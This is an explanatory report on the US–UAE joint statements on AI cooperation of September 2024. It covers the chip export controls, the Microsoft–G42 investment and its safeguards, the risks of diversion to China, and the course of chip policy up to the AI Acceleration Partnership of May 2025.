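# The US–UAE joint statement on AI cooperation of September 2024

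## The Microsoft–G42 deal and US export controls before the visit

On 23 September 2024 President Joe Biden received Mohamed bin Zayed, president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), at the White House, and the two governments issued two statements. The two national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Tahnoon bin Zayed, signed a short statement on artificial intelligence (AI), the White House's *United States and United Arab Emirates Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024; "the AI statement"). The White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan* (2024; "the leaders' statement") covers AI along with trade, energy, space, defence and regional affairs.

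The background to both texts was a dispute over computer chips that dated back to at least 2023. The UAE wanted to buy large numbers of the best American chips, and some in Washington feared that China would end up using them.

### Chips, licences and Country Groups

Developers train and run large AI models on thousands of specialised processors working together. The American company Nvidia leads the market for these chips, and its H100 was among those Emirati buyers sought in 2024. The US government treats such chips as strategic goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies this on the grounds that models trained on them can help design weapons of mass destruction and other advanced arms, and that China wants the chips in order to overtake the United States militarily.

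The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. An export licence is its permission to send a controlled item to a named recipient, often with conditions. Whether a seller needs one depends on the item, the buyer and the country. BIS keeps lists of countries called Country Groups. In its *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, Group A holds partners and members of arms-control regimes, Group B is a long general list, and each column of Group D covers a specific concern: national security (D:1), nuclear (D:2), chemical and biological (D:3), missile technology (D:4), or a US arms embargo (D:5).

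A country can be on several lists at once, and the UAE was on B, D:3 and D:4. As BIS later explained in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the B listing let exporters ship some goods without a licence, but the D listings limited that permission. For example, an American manufacturer could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile technology controls at an Emirati defence fair.

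US export controls on AI chips did not reach the Middle East until 2023. BIS's first chip controls, in October 2022, had applied to China and Macau. In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed a further licensing requirement on some sales of its A100 and H100 chips, which Reuters reported covered "some countries in the Middle East". Neither Nvidia nor the US government would name the countries, according to the German broadcaster DW. BIS issued the formal rule in October, and it took effect on 17 November 2023. The rule extended the licence requirement to every country in groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in the favoured groups A:5 or A:6. BIS said the reason was the risk of diversion to China and Macau, meaning the transfer of controlled goods, or remote use of them, to someone the exporting country had not approved.

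The UAE came under chip licensing because it was on a list of countries concerning missiles. The consequences were mild on paper, since BIS adopted a presumption of approval for sales to countries such as the UAE. It applied a presumption of denial only where the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country, a category that includes China.

Emirati officials still resented the listing. The fullest account of their complaints is *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published after a research trip in October 2024. One official objected to being "grouped with our crazy neighbors" (Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen are also in D:4) and pointed to the UAE's record of working with the United States on nuclear power and space. The official also complained that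 individual companies knew what BIS wanted of them but nobody had told the country how to get off the list, which made the government hesitant to cut more of its ties with China. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026), written when BIS moved the UAE to A:5, calls the old listing a "mixed signal" because it formally classed a close security partner as a serious diversion risk.

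### G42 and its chairman

The chip question centred on Group 42, or G42, an Abu Dhabi holding company for AI businesses that dates from 2018. Tahnoon bin Zayed is its chairman and controlling shareholder, according to Lim (2024) in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment*. He signed the AI statement as the UAE's national security adviser and also oversees several of the country's sovereign wealth funds.

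Because of this double role, US officials who pressed G42 about China were also pressing the Emirati government. When Tahnoon put his name to principles on "efficient licensing", he also chaired a company that stood to gain from it. The arrangement also benefits Washington, because a promise from G42 has the state behind it, as few corporate promises do.

G42 had worked with Chinese companies as it grew. It had links with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the biotechnology firm BGI Genomics, while Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company under US sanctions, supplied its technology infrastructure. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Biden officials had been pushing G42 to cut ties with Huawei and others (Fortune, 2023). The Wire China found further ties in corporate records, both for the company and for its chief executive, Peng Xiao. Within days Xiao told the Financial Times that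 G42 had to choose: "We cannot work with both sides." In December, Fortune (2023) reported that the company would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers and buy from American ones.

### Microsoft's $1.5 billion

Four months later, Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board (Microsoft, 2024). G42 would run its AI applications on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The two companies would also take cloud and AI services to the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa and support a $1 billion fund for developers. G42 does not seem to have been seeking money. Its executives told the CSIS researchers that they had wanted only a partnership, and Microsoft's executives said that G42's plans for a data centre in Kenya had persuaded them to invest.

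A side agreement set the deal apart from an ordinary investment. In a joint press release published by G42, the companies called it a "first of its kind Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Microsoft described it as binding and said it assured both governments that the companies would follow best practice in developing AI securely and responsibly. Despite the name, both announcements describe commitments made by the companies, and neither presents the agreement as a treaty between the two states.

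According to reporting relayed by CSIS, the deal forbids G42 to use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and requires it to ask Microsoft before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries. G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter, a state-controlled Emirati firm, after a scandal in 2019. DarkMatter had taken part in years of covert hacking and monitoring of journalists and activists, according to a Wired investigation that CSIS cites. If the reported terms are accurate, Microsoft is the first line of enforcement, and its seat on G42's board and $1.5 billion stake give it both a good view of G42's conduct and a reason not to find fault with it.

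US officials were involved in the deal, though accounts differ on how much. Microsoft described "close consultation" with both governments. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024) cites two reports of deeper US involvement. The Financial Times wrote that the investment "required negotiation" with the Biden administration and that G42 had agreed to remove its Huawei hardware, and Bloomberg reported that G42 had reached an understanding with the Commerce Department in 2023 to scale back its presence in China. The strongest claim comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute wary of the chip sales, which wrote in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) that the administration held up the investment until G42 made concessions.

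The motive is less in doubt, because a White House official stated it publicly. In June 2024, Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that Washington wanted "trusted digital infrastructure" in countries where the United States has a strong military or economic presence. Lim quotes him as saying that Microsoft as an alternative to Huawei was therefore something "we want to encourage". The administration had thus been treating the investment as part of its China policy for months before the leaders' statement welcomed it in September.

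### How American technology might reach China

The first argument against the sales is the risk of physical diversion, in which someone in the UAE, one of the world's busiest trading hubs, resells the chips or ships them onward. BIS wrote favourably about Emirati export controls in its 2026 notice, but still mentioned the danger that smuggling networks will exploit a "highly connected multi-modal logistics network". Physical diversion is the easiest of the risks to check for, since an inspector can walk into a data centre and count the servers.

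Counting servers does not prevent remote access, because a customer in China can rent time on a chip that never leaves Abu Dhabi. To prevent that, the operator has to know who its customers are and who is behind them, and monitor what they run. The CSIS paper expresses doubt that existing security frameworks do this well enough.

Another risk is theft of the models that the chips train or run. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, so anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it. If American companies host their models in Emirati data centres, a hacker or a disloyal employee there could copy the weights. Know-how can also leak more slowly, through engineers and business partners who deal with both sides.

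In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to place G42 and 13 affiliates and subsidiaries on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. He warned that American hardware and software were "at significant risk for diversion" to G42's affiliates in China, The National (2024) reported. G42 categorically denied the letter's allegations about links to the Chinese government and its military industry, according to AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024). In a statement carried by EnterpriseAM, it added that since 2022 its strategy in advanced technology had been to align fully with US partners "and not to engage with Chinese companies". However, a senior G42 representative later told the CSIS researchers that the company sold its shares in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor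 in November 2023. The two accounts are consistent only if passive shareholdings do not count as engagement.

Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the holdings had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment vehicle that Tahnoon also oversees. CSIS calls this more of a reorganisation than a true divestment, which seems right. The transfer gives reason to doubt G42's candour and leaves Emirati money invested in Chinese technology companies, but it is not evidence of a leak, because a shareholding in ByteDance does not give Beijing chips or model weights.

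The most serious allegation became public a year after the visit, in the Financial Times' *China upgraded missiles using UAE technology, Biden spies said* (2025). According to the summary in Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, US agencies obtained intelligence in 2022 that G42 had provided Huawei with technology, including software to optimise missile flight, and that China used it to improve its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. It was unclear whether G42 knew of any military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law. FDD called G42's involvement unconfirmed but wanted Washington to consider suspending technology transfers because of the story. The minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee describe what G42 provided as US technology, which is more than Middle East Eye's summary supports.

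If the intelligence was right, it is evidence of a channel for passing know-how to Huawei that was open before G42 began its clean-up. It would also mean that the Biden administration let the Microsoft deal go ahead knowing of the allegation, since officials were already debating in 2022 how it should affect relations with the UAE. The press accounts of Gallagher's letter, the Lunate transfer and the missile report do not document any American AI chip passing from G42 to China. They do give reason to doubt the company's word, which matters a good deal because so many of the safeguards depend on it.

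In reply, G42 told the CSIS researchers that it had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although a representative conceded that much of it had already lost a good part of its value. Microsoft officials said that their staff had visited and watched Huawei equipment being removed. Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions* (2024) reports that the new data centres use only Western hardware, employ no Chinese nationals, and keep their encrypted computing systems physically separate from the cameras and the cooling. It also describes constant monitoring that might show a customer training a dangerously large model. G42 also hired US Defense Department contractors to attack its defences and look for weaknesses.

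Most of these measures are aimed at break-ins and hidden access through Chinese equipment, and they look serious for those purposes, although the contractors worked for G42, not the Pentagon. For remote access, the main protection is G42's monitoring and screening of its own customers.

### What the CSIS researchers found

In the CSIS study, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of CSIS, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment tried to check such claims in person. They interviewed senior Emirati officials and executives of both companies, spoke to US and allied officials, and toured a data centre that G42 and its subsidiary Khazna had built for Microsoft. The UAE embassy in Washington helped to arrange the trip and suggested people to meet, though the delegation was free to decline. The Emirati government paid for travel and accommodation for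 some members, but not for those from RAND. The study states that the government neither funded the research nor had any say in the text. Much of the study still consists of what interested parties said in private and should be read with that in mind, but its judgments are less favourable than a host would have wished.

G42's security appeared to match ordinary commercial practice, according to the paper, which found no evidence against the company's account but could not fully verify it. Documents shown by G42 list more than 100 controls from a US government standard, along with the conditions of its export licences, such as inspections, record-keeping and notifying BIS of non-compliance. The paper's reservation is that commercial data centres guard against criminals and privacy breaches, and that this level of security may not stop a determined attack by the Chinese state. It applies the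 same concern to data centres in the United States, citing a RAND analysis which found that no AI company or cloud provider yet protects model weights well enough. This weakens the argument against the UAE in particular, though it does not make the chips there safer.

They were more sceptical about China. G42 had separated itself from Chinese technology in AI, but other Emirati companies had not. The state-owned telecoms company e& signed a memorandum with Huawei in February 2024 that extends to data centres, and e& has owned 40 percent of Khazna, the builder of Microsoft's sites, since 2021. One government strategist told them that complete decoupling from China was "anathema" to Emirati policymakers. They also found it odd that Beijing had not complained about the removal of Huawei's equipment, and wondered whether the two countries had a quiet understanding. This is their weakest point,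 since Beijing's silence could have many causes. They advised Washington to support Microsoft's projects in the UAE and to be careful about endorsing anything larger.

### What the UAE wanted, and what it already had

The officials whom CSIS interviewed wanted a clear way out of D:4 and rules that would outlast a change of president. "We understand your concerns, but as a partner we need stability," one of them said. G42's executives wanted more chips than the Microsoft deal would bring, and complained that compliance costs were losing them customers to less careful rivals. The demand for chips was tied to a national plan, with government strategists speaking of drawing 20 percent of the non-oil economy from AI by 2031. According to a senior Microsoft representative, Huawei was using the slow American approvals "to the extreme" in its efforts to win the Emiratis back. These conversations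 took place in October 2024, after the visit, which had evidently not settled the matter. But the grievances predated the visit and are the best available guide to the concerns the UAE raised there.

On 13 September 2024, ten days before the two presidents met, Semafor reported that the United States had approved the sale of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 earlier that year. The order included a sizeable number of H100s, which G42 was just beginning to install. The report of the approval relies on one unnamed person with knowledge of the matter, and both G42 and Nvidia declined to comment. It is consistent with the CSIS study, which describes US approval for "relatively modest clusters" of chips for G42, separate from the licence for a Microsoft-operated site that followed in late 2024. If Semafor's source was right, G42 got its first licences under the 2023 rule before Sullivan and Tahnoon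 signed anything, helped by its security measures and its break with Chinese suppliers.

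## What the two statements of 23 September 2024 say

Before their talks, the two presidents made brief remarks in the Oval Office. According to the White House transcript, Biden said a shared taste for "making big bets" was a cornerstone of the two countries' cooperation in AI, clean energy and space. He also announced that the UAE would become a Major Defense Partner. He did not mention chips, and neither written statement contains a commitment on them.

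According to *UAE President welcomes framework promoting AI cooperation with US* (2024), on the UAE President's website, Sullivan and Tahnoon endorsed the AI statement at the White House after the presidents had met. In their own statement, the presidents "welcomed" the advisers' principles and summarised them in one sentence. That summary omits licensing, the subject Emirati buyers cared about most, and the presidents' statement does not mention the memorandum of understanding that the advisers promised.

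There seems to have been no separate fact sheet on AI. The White House's list of the day's releases (2024) includes fact sheets on Atlantic cooperation and Biden's climate record, but its only items on the UAE are the two statements and the Oval Office remarks. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *The U.A.E.’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also refers to "two joint statements" from the visit.

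### The eight areas of cooperation

The AI statement lists eight areas in which the two governments "intend to closely collaborate". The table shows what each would require in practice and how much of that the White House text specifies.

| Area | What it would take in practice | Specifics in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Both governments support the same international standards and apply them at home | No particular standard or forum |
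| Regulatory alignment | One or both governments change their rules on AI and related technologies | No law, agency or deadline |
| Ethical research | Money and laboratories for work on bias and fairness | No funder or budget |
| Cybersecurity | Joint planning for attacks on critical infrastructure | No agency or exercise |
| Trusted trade and investment | Quicker licensing decisions and help for investors | No type of licence, time limit or quantity |
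| Talent | Joint training and workshops for researchers, engineers and policymakers | The kind of activity, but no host or start date |
| Clean energy | New clean power for AI systems | An existing programme, the Partnership for Accelerating Clean Energy (PACE) |
| Developing countries | Training and AI infrastructure abroad | An emphasis on the Middle East and North Africa, but no project |

None of the eight areas has a date, a sum of money, or an official or agency responsible for results. The first includes a promise to promote AI that safeguards "human rights and fundamental freedoms". That promise could have consequences in the UAE, which has a history of covert surveillance, but the two governments set up no way to check whether it is kept.

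Joint statements are often vague, but the leaders' statement gives many figures where companies had something to announce. Under PACE, for example, it records that Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, is taking 35 percent of a hydrogen and ammonia plant that ExxonMobil has proposed in Texas, and that the Emirati firm AMEA Power is aiming for 5 gigawatts of renewable energy in Africa by 2030. It is vague about AI cooperation between the two governments apparently because there was nothing yet to quantify.

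### Aligning the rules

The clause on regulation commits the two sides to furthering "the alignment of regulatory frameworks and rules for AI and related technologies". Its purposes include safeguarding national security interests, enabling "trusted investments" and protecting advanced technologies. It does not specify which country is to change its rules.

Officials in Washington could take the clause to mean that the UAE would adopt controls like their own by screening customers, stopping re-exports and keeping Chinese suppliers away from sensitive systems. That reading would fit *MbZ Visits Washington* (2024), the Washington Institute's preview of the visit. The preview predicted that the administration would ask the UAE to back up its statements about technological separation from China and would want more reassurance about the protection of American defence know-how.

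Emirati officials could see the same words as a way out of Country Group D:4. If the two countries' rules matched, the United States would have less reason to keep treating the UAE as a diversion risk. Alignment also had a drawback for them, because they wanted independence as well as access. In the Business Recorder's *UAE seeks closer AI, tech ties in Biden talks as China interest* (2024), officials argue that the UAE must control its own AI so that no outsider can shut it down or alter it. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the Emirati president, objected to a future in which someone else decides whether his country gets the latest version. The AI statement accommodates this view by recognising the importance of each nation pursuing its own AI strategy.

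### "Efficient licensing"

The two statements mention licences only once, in the clause on trade and investment, where the two governments say they will "support and facilitate bilateral investment and efficient licensing" to develop "robust and secure AI infrastructure". The clause does not specify the kind of licence, but given the dispute, it almost certainly means US export licences for chips and servers. Efficient licensing was therefore mostly something the UAE wanted from the United States, although the clause presents it as a joint aim.

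The word "efficient" describes the speed of a decision, so BIS could act efficiently and still refuse an application or approve it with heavy conditions. The Emiratis would naturally have read the clause to mean faster approval of larger orders. BIS already presumed approval for most sales to the UAE, so the clause addressed the complaints about delay without changing the rule. The words "trusted" and "secure" also gave American officials grounds to take longer when they had doubts about a buyer.

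More generous policies were under discussion. Under one of several options for exports to the Gulf that Dent and Rumley set out in a Washington Institute note on semiconductors, the United States would keep the licence requirement but presume approval for all advanced chips once the purchasing country had given certain assurances. They thought many in the Gulf would welcome this, but warned that assurances "would not remove the inherent risk" to American technology. The phrase "efficient licensing" could describe either this policy or the existing one with more staff, which is probably why both advisers could endorse it.

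### No chips and no China

The AI statement does not contain the words "chips", "semiconductors" or "China", and it does not mention export controls, Microsoft or G42. The leaders' statement mentions semiconductors once, in a passage on mining that lists them with batteries, wind turbines and electric vehicles as products that need critical minerals.

The closest either statement comes to mentioning the diversion problem is a sentence about technology cooperation in the leaders' statement. According to the White House text, "this partnership incorporates safeguards to protect the national security of both countries" while also facilitating "the protection of advanced U.S. technologies". The corresponding clause of the AI statement refers only to "advanced technologies". The leaders' statement therefore specifies that U.S. technology needed protecting, but it still does not identify who posed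 the threat.

It is also unclear which partnership the sentence refers to. If it is the Microsoft–G42 partnership, the safeguards are presumably those of the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement described above. If it is the whole relationship between the two countries, the presidents claimed that safeguards existed without identifying any. Elsewhere they stressed the need to "intercept illicit shipments of weaponry and technology", but in a passage about regional threats and piracy, not data centres.

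Leaving China out probably suited the Emiratis. Their president had been in Beijing in May, where Xi Jinping called for closer cooperation on AI, and in July the two countries' air forces had trained together in Xinjiang, as CSIS notes. A text that named China as the danger would have been awkward for them to sign. The omission mattered little to the Americans as long as BIS still decided on every licence.

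The two countries therefore made no commitments on chips in either statement. The United States did not promise to sell any, and the UAE did not promise to keep them from any third party. The subject may well have come up in private. GZERO Media's *Biden and Sheikh Mohammed talk AI* (2024) reports that the Emirati president asked Biden for better access to US technology. Two days after the White House meeting, Sheikh Mohammed and Tahnoon met Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes BIS. The official Emirati account, WAM's *UAE President and US Secretary of Commerce discuss importance of technology investment* (2024), covers investment in AI infrastructure but does not mention licences.

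### Legal status

Neither statement is a treaty or other binding agreement. *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires the parties to a binding agreement to intend to be legally bound, and normally to state their undertakings precisely enough for someone to judge whether they have kept them. The regulation gives a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" as an example that is too vague. A promise to facilitate efficient licensing is not much more precise.

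The verbs in the AI statement also suggest that it is not binding. *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice Relating* to non-binding instruments, a submission to the UN's International Law Commission, explains that American officials reserve "shall" and "agree" for binding texts. The AI statement contains neither word and instead uses "affirm", "recognize" and "intend". The two names at the end make no difference, because under the regulation the form of a document does not settle its status.

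The US government also avoids calling non-binding texts "agreements", because the word suggests legal force. CSIS used the word loosely when it called the result of the visit a "bilateral AI cooperation agreement".

The statement did not license any exports or change any rules, and the UAE remained in US export control country groups D:3 and D:4. Its force was political, in that officials in either country could cite it when they wanted a colleague to move faster or a partner to be more careful.

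### The promised memorandum

The AI statement contains one instruction. The two presidents had "directed relevant officials" to develop a government-to-government memorandum of understanding on AI, "overseen by a High-Level Mechanism". The statement describes this body only by saying that it "includes the appropriate talents and experience to accomplish the task". It does not name the body's members or chair, or give a date for its first meeting. The body's job is also unclear, since the sentence could mean that it was to supervise the drafting of the memorandum or to oversee the cooperation that followed.

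The memorandum had no deadline, although the US election was six weeks away and Biden had less than four months left in office. If it had been finished, Congress would probably have received the text. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains that since 2023 the State Department has had to send Congress any non-binding instrument likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, and to publish most of them. The regulation generally exempts texts that record the general outcomes of a meeting and come out within 30 days, as the AI statement did. A detailed memorandum on AI would have been less likely to qualify for that exemption.

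The White House later described the results in grander terms. After Sullivan called the Emirati president on 2 October, the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Call with His Highness President* (2024) referred to "important understandings concluded" during the visit. The phrase might hint at private assurances beyond the published principles, but it might equally be diplomatic language for the principles themselves, and we can't tell which from the readout.

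### Microsoft, G42 and the Kenya project

The leaders' statement is more specific about companies. The presidents welcomed Microsoft's investment in G42 and the two companies' plans in Kenya, where 1 gigawatt of geothermal energy is to power data centres for cloud and AI services. By comparison, the three data centres that G42 and Khazna were building for Microsoft in the UAE total 160 megawatts, according to CSIS, less than a sixth as much.

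The Kenyan plans also include language models for local use and an innovation laboratory for East Africa. The companies had announced the $1 billion package in May 2024, when Kenya's president, William Ruto, visited Washington. Soliman (2024), in *The UAE and US elevate tech to a cornerstone of their relationship*, adds that the package covers wider internet access and a new cloud region (a group of data centres serving one part of the world).

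The project suited the White House's aim of offering an alternative to Huawei, but it remained a private venture. The two presidents praised it but offered no public money. The partnership only "hopes to encourage" the project's vaguer parts, such as new investment in connectivity.

### The nuclear comparison

In their leaders' statement, the presidents also praised the "123 Agreement" on civil nuclear cooperation that the two countries signed in 2009, named after the section of the US Atomic Energy Act that governs such agreements. They called it the "gold standard" for "securing and propelling the next generation of technologies". This praise is not in the passage on AI, and the presidents did not propose an AI version of the agreement. But "the next generation of technologies" covers much more than reactors, and the praise is consistent with Emirati officials' appeal to their nuclear record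 in the dispute over chips.

As part of the nuclear arrangement, the UAE undertook not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two routes to material for a bomb. This prohibition is clear, and inspectors can look for plants that would break it. A comparable AI commitment might ban renting chips to Chinese customers and include a right to inspect the operator's records, but the 2024 principles contain nothing like it. Even the nuclear pledge may not be permanent. The Washington Institute's preview suggested that the Emirati president might explore a way out of it if Iran or another neighbour developed nuclear weapons.

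### Major Defense Partner

The most tangible result of the day was Biden's recognition of the UAE as a Major Defense Partner, a status previously held only by India, which received it in 2016. In their statement, the leaders predict "unprecedented cooperation through joint training, exercises, and military-to-military collaboration", including between the Emirati and Indian forces. *Defence and Connectivity*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, notes that the statement gives no further details.

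The defence designation is separate from the AI principles, though the two presidents gave "cooperation in advanced technology and acquisition" as one of the reasons for it. They attached no export privilege to it. Middle East Eye's *US names UAE major defence partner as Middle East tensions soar* (2024) reported that the designation "could" make the UAE eligible for more sophisticated American weapons, but the presidents decided only to "explore potential investment in our most advanced defense systems". An earlier plan to sell the UAE F-35 fighters had stalled after reports that China was building a military facility there, so the worry about China affected arms as well as chips. US officials later cited the designation when they eased export rules.

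### Reactions in September 2024

Reactions in the Gulf were warm. The National ran an editorial headlined *Historic White House visit shows the UAE and US have never been closer* (2024). Nukta's *Inside Sheikh Mohamed's US visit* (2024) reproduced a post in which G42 said it was proud of the strengthened partnership on AI. Soliman, writing for the Middle East Institute in Washington, called the leaders' statement "one of the most extensive yet" and saw it as a move away from a relationship based on oil. He is right that it covers many subjects, but that does not show how much the two governments had settled.

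Some of the enthusiasm rested on the mistaken belief that the two countries had already signed a memorandum of understanding. *UAE-US cooperation MoU ushers in a new era for the UAE's AI ambitions* (Al Khawaldeh, 2024), in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad, reported that they had signed one that Monday. The article then lists the contents of the AI statement, so Al Khawaldeh evidently mistook the principles for the memorandum they promised. GZERO Media correctly reported that Biden had directed officials to begin drafting a memorandum. *United States and United Arab Emirates promote cooperation on artificial intelligence*, by the lawyers King and Rossiter (2024), also correctly says that the two countries "intend" to cooperate and to develop a memorandum.

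The sharpest criticism concerned Sudan. Three days before the meeting, five members of Congress had urged Biden to press the UAE to stop supporting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that Biden had accused of ethnic cleansing. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Jayapal (2024), cites a UN panel that found allegations of Emirati military aid to the RSF credible. The UAE denies supporting the group. In the leaders' statement, the two presidents expressed alarm at atrocities in Sudan and called for those responsible to be held accountable, but they did not mention any outside supplier of arms.

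Gavin (2024), in *Washington’s Mixed Messages on Fueling the War in Sudan*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, asked why Washington had made itself party to a "grotesque charade". She hoped the UAE had privately made a real concession in exchange for the flattering text, but saw no evidence of one. Her objection is also relevant to the AI statement, which likewise leaves out the main point of dispute, so readers have to trust that officials dealt with it privately.

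An Emirati analyst close to officials in Abu Dhabi told Middle East Eye that the UAE's president had probably not expected Biden to resolve the issue of chip restrictions. The aim was to win over the permanent officials in Washington, whom the analyst called "the deep state", and to have the restrictions eventually relaxed under whoever won the November election.

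## From the promised memorandum to the May 2025 agreement

### What became of the memorandum

There appears to be no public record that the two governments ever signed the memorandum of understanding promised in the AI statement. The only specific claim that they did comes from BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems. In August 2025 it updated a news item on its website, Werner (2024), *United States and United Arab Emirates Strengthen Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, to say that the governments signed the memorandum in January 2025 and launched a Joint AI Council by March. The update gives no source for either event and does not name the signatories.

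There are good reasons to doubt the claim. A detailed memorandum would probably have gone to Congress under the reporting rules described above. When the two countries reached their AI agreement in May 2025, the US Commerce Department called it a "new" government-to-government framework and did not mention an earlier one. Officials from both countries held economic talks in Abu Dhabi in January 2026. Middle East AI News' *US-UAE Science & Technology Agreement back on the table* (2026) lists among the topics a science and technology agreement that the Biden administration had proposed in 2023, but not the AI memorandum.

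The two countries did sign a different memorandum, on energy and AI. The Emirati industry minister, Sultan Al Jaber, and the US Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, signed it, according to *UAE US partner to enhance collaboration in energy and AI*. Bhandari (2025), in *UAE and US Elevate Strategic Partnership*, dates the signing to 3 November 2025. This memorandum came from other ministries and had a narrower subject than the 2024 one, which most likely lapsed when Biden left office.

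### Chip policy after the visit

The first change in US chip policy after the visit applied to many countries besides the UAE. On 2 October 2024, nine days after the White House meeting, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) took effect. It opened the existing Validated End User programme to data centres. The programme lets the US government vet a foreign buyer in advance, after which American exporters can ship certain goods to that buyer without applying for a licence (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

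Four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) had to vet and approve each data centre, and they could ask for detailed information about its customers. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Data Center Validated End User Program* lists other requirements, such as a plan for keeping banned suppliers out of the supply chain. The host country's government also had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe.

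This programme came closer to the "efficient licensing" of the AI statement than anything else the Biden administration did after the visit. Emirati officials told the CSIS researchers that it was a promising step towards more predictable rules. But BIS must have drafted most of the rule before the visit, and the rule gave the UAE no special treatment. The law firm King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* names Laos, Pakistan and Vietnam among the other countries whose data centres could apply. The AI statement could hardly have served as the required assurance, since the UAE promised nothing in it about chips.

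Microsoft was waiting for an ordinary licence to send chips to a site it operated in the UAE. Concern about China had delayed the decision, and in September 2024 Brad Smith complained to the Financial Times that companies needed "clarity and consistency" on export controls. In December, Axios reported that the government had granted the licence and, citing unnamed sources, described its conditions. Microsoft had to deny access to people from arms-embargoed countries, anyone on the Entity List, the Chinese government, people physically in China and staff of any organisation headquartered there. The licence also prohibited using the chips to train models for people from arms-embargoed countries.

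The licence's ban on people "physically in China" makes sense only if it covers remote use, because they could not use a facility in the Emirates in person. The licence therefore addressed the remote-access problem directly, which neither statement of September 2024 did. One of Axios's sources said the licence was approved in September, the month of the visit, but gave no day, so the approval may have come before or after the AI statement.

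On 15 January 2025, however, in the Biden administration's last week, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for certain advanced chips worldwide and introduced the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Reuters, in a report carried as KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, placed the Gulf states in the middle one, with limited access to chips. The same administration had endorsed "efficient licensing" with the UAE less than four months earlier. Companies could avoid some of the limits through a "universal" validated status, which would let them build data centres almost anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, according to an official notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*.

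Companies were to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it in the meantime. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". On the same day, BIS warned the public about the possible consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models.

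This returned the UAE to its position of September 2024. The 2023 controls still applied, so every sale of advanced chips to the country needed a licence (Just Security, *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, 2026).

### The AI Acceleration Partnership

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, the two governments announced the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. They described it in several press releases but do not appear to have published the agreement itself. Outsiders therefore know its terms only from summaries, and each government stressed the parts it liked.

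The most visible part is a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it would cover 10 square miles, have a capacity of 5 gigawatts and be the largest outside the United States. G42 would build it and run it with American companies, starting with 1 gigawatt. The release quotes Tahnoon as chairman of Abu Dhabi's AI council but does not mention that he also chairs G42.

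In return, the UAE promised to invest in the United States. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a commitment to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". Read literally, this would require another 5 gigawatts in the United States to match a full campus in Abu Dhabi. But the fact sheet sets no deadline, and "finance" could mean anything from full ownership to a loan. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) refers to an American undertaking to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, but does not mention matching data centre capacity.

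The announcements contain firmer security commitments than the 2024 texts. The UAE committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion" and to aligning its national security regulations more closely with those of the United States. The campus's computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft). The two governments would also work on stricter identity checks on customers.

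These terms deal with remote access mainly by restricting who can sell computing time. The sellers still have to identify their customers, and improved checks were left for later. Physical diversion also remained a concern. In February 2025 a source told Reuters that organised smugglers were moving AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE.

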